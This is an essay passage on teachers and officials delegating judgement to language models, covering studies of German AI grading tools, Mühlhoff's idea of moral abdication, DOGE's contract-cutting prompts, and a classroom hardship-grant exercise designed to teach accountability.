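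Combining the two would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign some discussion groups to learn a list of non-delegable decisions, others to argue about the reasons for and against it, and the rest to study an unrelated topic. Some weeks later, in what looked like a separate exercise, every student would face the real version of the Karlsruhe choice, which about 30 per cent of participants there delegated to an AI. If a class reduced this to 23 per cent, a drop of the same size as the one in meat purchases in the follow-up, then for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it the researchers would need about

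(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.23 × 0.77) / 0.07² ≈ 620

students in each of the three conditions. They would need more if students in the same discussion group influenced one another, as the pledges suggest they do. They should also include a choice that students could sensibly delegate, such as drawing up a timetable. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish a student who had learned which decisions to keep from one who now refused all help.

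## Grading and coursework that require someone to answer for a decision

Students learn about responsibility partly from how teachers treat their own work. Suppose a teacher sets 28 students an essay on whether to lower the voting age to 14. She pastes each essay into a language model, asks for a mark out of 100 and a paragraph of feedback, and copies both into her records. When a student called Lena asks why she got 68, the teacher can only repeat the model's paragraph because she hasn't read the essay.

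### What the teacher handed over

In *New open-access article*, a summary of his paper *From delegation to moral abdication*, Rainer Mühlhoff (2026) proposes classifying such uses of language models by the prompts people write and how they work with the answers, whereas AI systems are often sorted by sector, task or level of risk. His two criteria are how much judgement the user delegates and how much "epistemic control" she keeps, meaning control over the knowledge the model draws on when it processes the prompt.

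The teacher can have more control over what the model works from and still delegate more judgement to it. If she asks it to list the countries where 16-year-olds can vote, she delegates hardly any judgement, but she doesn't know where the list comes from. If she gives it her marking scheme and three sample essays and asks for a verdict on Lena's, she controls more of what it works from but delegates a lot of judgement. Both requests go into the same chat window, and Mühlhoff warns that interfaces can hide how much judgement people are delegating.

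He therefore treats prompts as "delegation artifacts", evidence of how a user has divided the thinking and the moral weighing between herself and the system. Besides grading, his paper discusses terminating contracts in public administration. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to pick out contracts related to veterans' health for possible cancellation. In the prompt, which *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts* reprints, DOGE told the model to mark a contract as "munchable" if in-house employees could easily do the work. For one type of contract, the model was to "be more aggressive about termination". The prompt shows that DOGE left the model to judge what hospital staff could easily take on.

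For Mühlhoff, using a language model is ethically defensible only as long as the model remains a tool. The user has to keep control over the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Where these conditions are missing, delegation threatens to become what he calls moral abdication. Applied to three prompts for Lena's essay, they give quite different results:

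| Prompt | Judgement delegated | Control over the knowledge used | What the teacher can tell Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct the grammar" | Little, if she decides how much mistakes matter | She can check each correction herself | Which sentences were wrong, and why |
| "Apply my rubric" | A good deal, such as whether an argument is developed enough | She chose the criteria but not how the model interprets them | What the criteria are, but not why Lena missed one |
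| "Give a grade" | Nearly all, including what makes an essay good | Almost none | That the model gave it 68 |

A teacher who grades with an AI tool may believe that she is applying a rubric when she has delegated the choice of criteria as well as the marking. *Automatisierte Korrektur mit KI?* (Mühlhoff and Quägwer, 2026) reports a test of two German grading tools. One of them, Edaira, generates marking criteria from the assignment, and a busy teacher can accept them unchanged. Edaira also grades four aspects of a pupil's language and gives a separate language score from 0 to 12, but nobody has documented how it gets from the grades to the score.

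A prompt is only partial evidence of whether a teacher made the decision herself, though. One teacher might read Lena's essay, settle on 72, and then ask the model to apply the rubric so that she can reconsider the points where its assessment differs from hers. Another might send the same prompt and copy the answer. A head teacher would need to see the notes they made before using the model to tell the two apart. Mühlhoff's condition about knowledge is also too strict if he means it literally. Nobody can inspect everything a language model has learned, so the condition would rule out using one even to correct commas. It seems more workable to require that the teacher can check the output against something she understands.

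### Would a machine's marks be more consistent?

The company fobizz says that more than 500,000 teachers at over 7,500 schools use its AI service, according to heise online's *38C3*. For *Chatbots im Schulunterricht*, Mühlhoff and Henningsen (2024) wrote ten essays of varying quality about the voting age and used them to test fobizz's grading assistant. The assistant missed a simple false claim in all five runs. Mühlhoff and Quägwer then used the same essays to test Edaira and FelloFish, a writing assistant for pupils that also scores their work. Each tool marked every essay ten times.

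FelloFish's marks for the same essay varied by up to 24 percentage points, and by 12 on average for essays written by people. Edaira's varied by up to 35 points, and by 19 on average. One essay did not answer the question and instead described a trip to an outdoor swimming pool. FelloFish gave it zero every time, while Edaira gave it between 6 and 19 per cent, entirely for its language.

Defenders of machine grading reply that teachers are inconsistent too. Mühlhoff (2026), in *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht*, answers that his tests never compared machines with teachers, and that human mistakes don't show that a machine is good enough. He is right, but a better machine might still treat Lena more fairly than her teacher does. Mühlhoff himself cites a 2026 study by Huang, Palermo and Wilson in which a specially tuned GPT-4o came close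 to human agreement on 1,768 English texts by pupils in grades 3 and 4. The American research organisation RAND found that its best automatic grading method matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

In August 2026 the company fobizz announced that it would no longer offer its grading tool by default. In the statement Mühlhoff quotes, the company says that language models give different marks for the same input, and that this is a structural limitation which better prompts won't remove.

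That may be too pessimistic about consistency, because a school could have the model mark each essay several times and use the average. If single marks for an essay have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the runs are independent, the average of ten has a standard deviation of only

6 / √10 ≈ 1.9 points.

However, averaging can't remove a preference that appears in every run. FelloFish's feedback includes sample sentences for pupils to use. Mühlhoff and Quägwer found that essays which copied these sentences scored on average 7.6 points higher than essays that made the same improvements in other words, and 13.6 points higher than essays the researchers had revised without the feedback. Mühlhoff has since conceded that no independent expert checked whether the versions were equally good, and that each was marked only once, so the result is reason for caution but not proof. University of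 Cambridge researchers expect that relying heavily on current models for marking at universities would make grades more alike, underrate brilliant work and reward style over substance.

Schools already have ways to make human marking more consistent. Furze, in *Don't use GenAI to grade student work*, recalls marking a final-year school English examination in Australia, where two people marked each script blind and experienced assessors moderated the results. This costs far more than running a model ten times. But a marker who gives a 68 when a colleague gives an 80 may have to defend that mark, so there is also someone who can explain it to Lena.

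### What Lena learns from her mark

Even a consistent 68 would not answer Lena's question if nobody had read her essay. We don't know what she would learn from this, because the German tests used invented essays and no real pupils. The incentives are clearer. One test essay had only three short sentences. When the researchers typed in the sentences that FelloFish suggested, the mark rose steeply after a single round, and by then the tool had written more of the text than the supposed pupil had. A pupil who discovers this has a good reason to let the tool write for her.

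Lena may also learn what counts as an answer when she questions a decision. If "the system gave it 68" is good enough at school, she has little reason to expect more from a benefit office ten years later. A teacher who writes "B+" without comment teaches much the same lesson, so this is an argument for giving reasons as well as against machine grading. It doesn't count against using a model to check grammar or comment on an ungraded draft, because Lena decides what to do with the suggestions.

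### Courses that start from human agency

Some students will arrive at an ethics course already used to asking a chatbot for moral verdicts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world language model use, describes users who repeatedly asked questions such as "am I selfish" and "do I owe her", accepted the answers without examining them, and confronted or cut off family members as a result. Some told the chatbot that it was "better at the moral math". These examples come from a group of conversations in which users' value judgements had become distorted, so they don't show how common the habit is. In a conference session, Shin (2026), who teaches business ethics at Berry College in Georgia, raised the same concern about coursework, since AI can now produce a list of stakeholders, a weighing of harms and benefits and a recommendation within seconds.

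A proposal by Peris and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Models of Agency in AI Ethics Education*, is aimed mainly at students who will build AI systems. These students usually learn that an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and that a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, that is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

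where P is the probability of each outcome and U is its value. Peris and Scantamburlo think this describes software well and people badly. It adds up gains and losses across different people, and it is concerned with what an action brings about, whatever the agent's reasons for choosing it.

They contrast it with "volitional agency", which draws on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. A human agent sets her own ends, can stop halfway to reconsider them, and can ask whether a way of reaching them fits what she values. They call this strong evaluation, whereas weak evaluation looks only for the most efficient means. Their example is a person who jumps into the sea after a drowning child, knowing that both will probably die. In their view, people select an AI system's values in advance, so students should think of it as acting on delegated purposes, for which the people who design, deploy and oversee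 it remain responsible.

Peris and Scantamburlo suggest an exercise in which students design a program that allocates scarce medical equipment during a pandemic. At first they have to save as many patients as possible, starting with patients of similar age and health and moving on to harder cases. Then they go through the same cases without that instruction, discuss what they think is right, and justify it. Finally, they compare the two sets of decisions. For example, if the program gave the last ventilator to a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old and the group later drew lots, the students have to explain the change.

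Nobody has reported testing the exercise. A test should have some groups do the second part first, because students may change their minds simply by seeing a case twice. The theory behind the exercise is also open to challenge. A programmer can give a low utility to outcomes that involve unfair treatment, so the formula doesn't commit anyone to counting only lives saved. Some philosophers also think a machine could be a moral agent without being conscious. A teacher can use the exercise without settling either dispute, because it makes students notice that somebody chose what the program would maximise.

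It also ends before any student has to face a patient who didn't get a ventilator. Courses seem to neglect accountability. Peris and Scantamburlo cite a review of AI ethics teaching which found that programmes cover privacy more often. UNESCO's 2024 AI competency framework for students does list human accountability as one of twelve competencies, and the draft AI literacy framework for schools that the European Commission and the OECD published in May 2025 has a part on managing AI, which covers choosing what work to give to a system and what to leave to people. But pupils can learn to define accountability without ever having to justify a decision to the person it hurt.

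### Illustration: one hardship grant and three applicants

The following exercise is an illustration of how a teacher could add that missing part. A college has £1,000 left in its hardship fund, enough for one grant, and its rules say only that the money is for students in serious need. Each student in the class gets three short applications:

- Amira owes £1,000 in rent and could be evicted in two weeks. She applied three days late because her mother was in hospital.
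- Ben needs a £1,000 laptop to finish his final-year project. He has the best marks of the three.
- Chloe has lost her evening job and can't pay her fees, so the college won't let her sit her exams. She received a grant last year.

The students first choose an applicant and write down their reasons by hand. This gives them practice noticing what matters in each file and weighing it before anyone suggests an answer. Experiments with other decisions suggest that committing to an answer first reduces over-reliance on a machine, though it can also make people cling to a bad first choice.

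The teacher then hands out a page of advice from a language model, with the prompt that produced it: "Rank these applicants by how much a grant would improve their chance of graduating." The model recommends Ben. The teacher has changed one fact on the page, which now says that Amira, not Chloe, received a grant last year. Students should find the error and also see that whoever wrote the prompt had already decided what the fund is for. In the industrial simulation, people checked more when their training included rare failures. But in other rounds the page should contain no errors, so that students also practise accepting good advice.

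Students then revise or confirm their choice and write down why. Someone who switches to Ben might say that she had underestimated how close he was to finishing. Someone who stays with Amira might say that graduating in June is little use to a person who is homeless in March. The aim is for students to change their minds for reasons they could repeat to someone else.

Signing the letter to the applicants probably trains students very little on its own, since some officials sign what they haven't read. But it establishes whose decision it was, and the class can discuss a recent American case on this point. In 2025 two DOGE staffers fed descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants into ChatGPT as part of a mass cancellation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*. In May 2026 a federal court held that the government could not escape liability by "scapegoating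 ChatGPT", which was its "chosen instrument", as the law firm Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports. A student who signs the letter is likewise answerable for any advice she adopted.

In the last step, the student explains the result to a classmate who plays a refused applicant. The classmate has a card with a fact that was not in the file, which for Amira might be that her landlord would accept half the rent now. The student has to listen, answer, and say whether she would reopen the case. This step comes closest to what Cuneen, following Dewey, means by responsibility, because the student has to pay attention to someone and may have to repair a mistake. The evidence for this step is indirect, since the people who made fewer errors when held accountable in the flight simulation weren't facing anyone they had harmed.

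A student could try to get through every step with AI:

| Step | What the teacher looks for | How a student could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Correct facts, and reasons that would still guide her if a detail changed | Look up a model's answer on her phone and copy it out |
| Read the advice | The false claim about Amira, and what the prompt left out | Ask a second model to find the faults |
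| Revise | The particular consideration that changed or confirmed her choice | Have a model invent reasons afterwards |
| Sign | A letter that matches her notes | Sign a letter that a model wrote and she never read |
| Explain | Honest answers that don't hide behind the rules or the advice | Memorise a script |

Handing out the files in class and putting phones away for the first 40 minutes would prevent most of this. Students could still openly use a model to draft the letter, as long as the letter states the conclusion they reached. The card makes a memorised script less useful because students can't prepare for the landlord's offer. Some honest students will also stumble, especially if they are nervous or speaking a second language. The teacher should let them keep their notes and mark the content of their answers rather than their fluency.

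She should also mark students' reasons, not their choice, because reasonable people could give the money to any of the three. A language model may help her with the marking. In a case study published by AALHE, an American association for the assessment of learning, a model used an established rubric to score students' essays on ethical reasoning. Its agreement with trained human raters varied substantially with the prompt. If the teacher marks the work first and then rereads only the papers where the model's score differs from hers, she stays within Mühlhoff's conditions and can still tell each student why they got their mark.

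### Large classes and busy offices

In a course of 150 students, reading each one's notes for six minutes would take 15 hours, and watching each one explain a decision for five minutes would take another 12.5. Few lecturers have that much time for one exercise. Students could instead work in threes, with one deciding, one playing the applicant and one taking notes, while the lecturer questions a random fifth of them. The questioning then takes two and a half hours. If she runs four such exercises in a year, each student has a

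1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 per cent

chance that she will question them at least once, which should discourage some of the faking. The drawback is that friends may be gentle with one another, so most students would get an easier conversation than a real applicant would give them.

Grading software could free up the hours for this. Mühlhoff, in *AI Tools in the Classroom?*, doubts that it will, because teachers report that checking a tool's output takes a lot of time, and he expects schools to fill any time they save with more classes and pupils. Carrigan, in *Three modes of working with LLMs in higher education*, thinks that academics can gain a lot from using a language model as a thinking partner, but that their working conditions push them towards outsourcing tasks to it instead. Neither gives figures, but if they are right, a lecturer whose college adds the hardship exercise to a full timetable may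 grade it the way Lena's teacher graded the essays.

Graduates will face the same pressure at work, although some employers value people who can explain their decisions. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a study of designers and developers, found that participants considered a language model most acceptable when a person kept the final decision and was clearly responsible for it. One software engineer said, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision." But people who believe this can still approve a model's output without checking it when they have forty cases due that day.

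A course can at least let students experience that pressure before they start work. The teacher could repeat the exercise with 20 applications and ten minutes, or 30 seconds each. Nobody can weigh a case like Amira's in that time, so the students would have to choose which files to read properly, then write a short note telling a manager which decisions they had not really made. Some managers will ignore such a note. But Sidley points out that the problems in the ChatGPT case could arise with any language model a company uses, so a graduate who asks for more time may find that her employer's lawyers agree with her.
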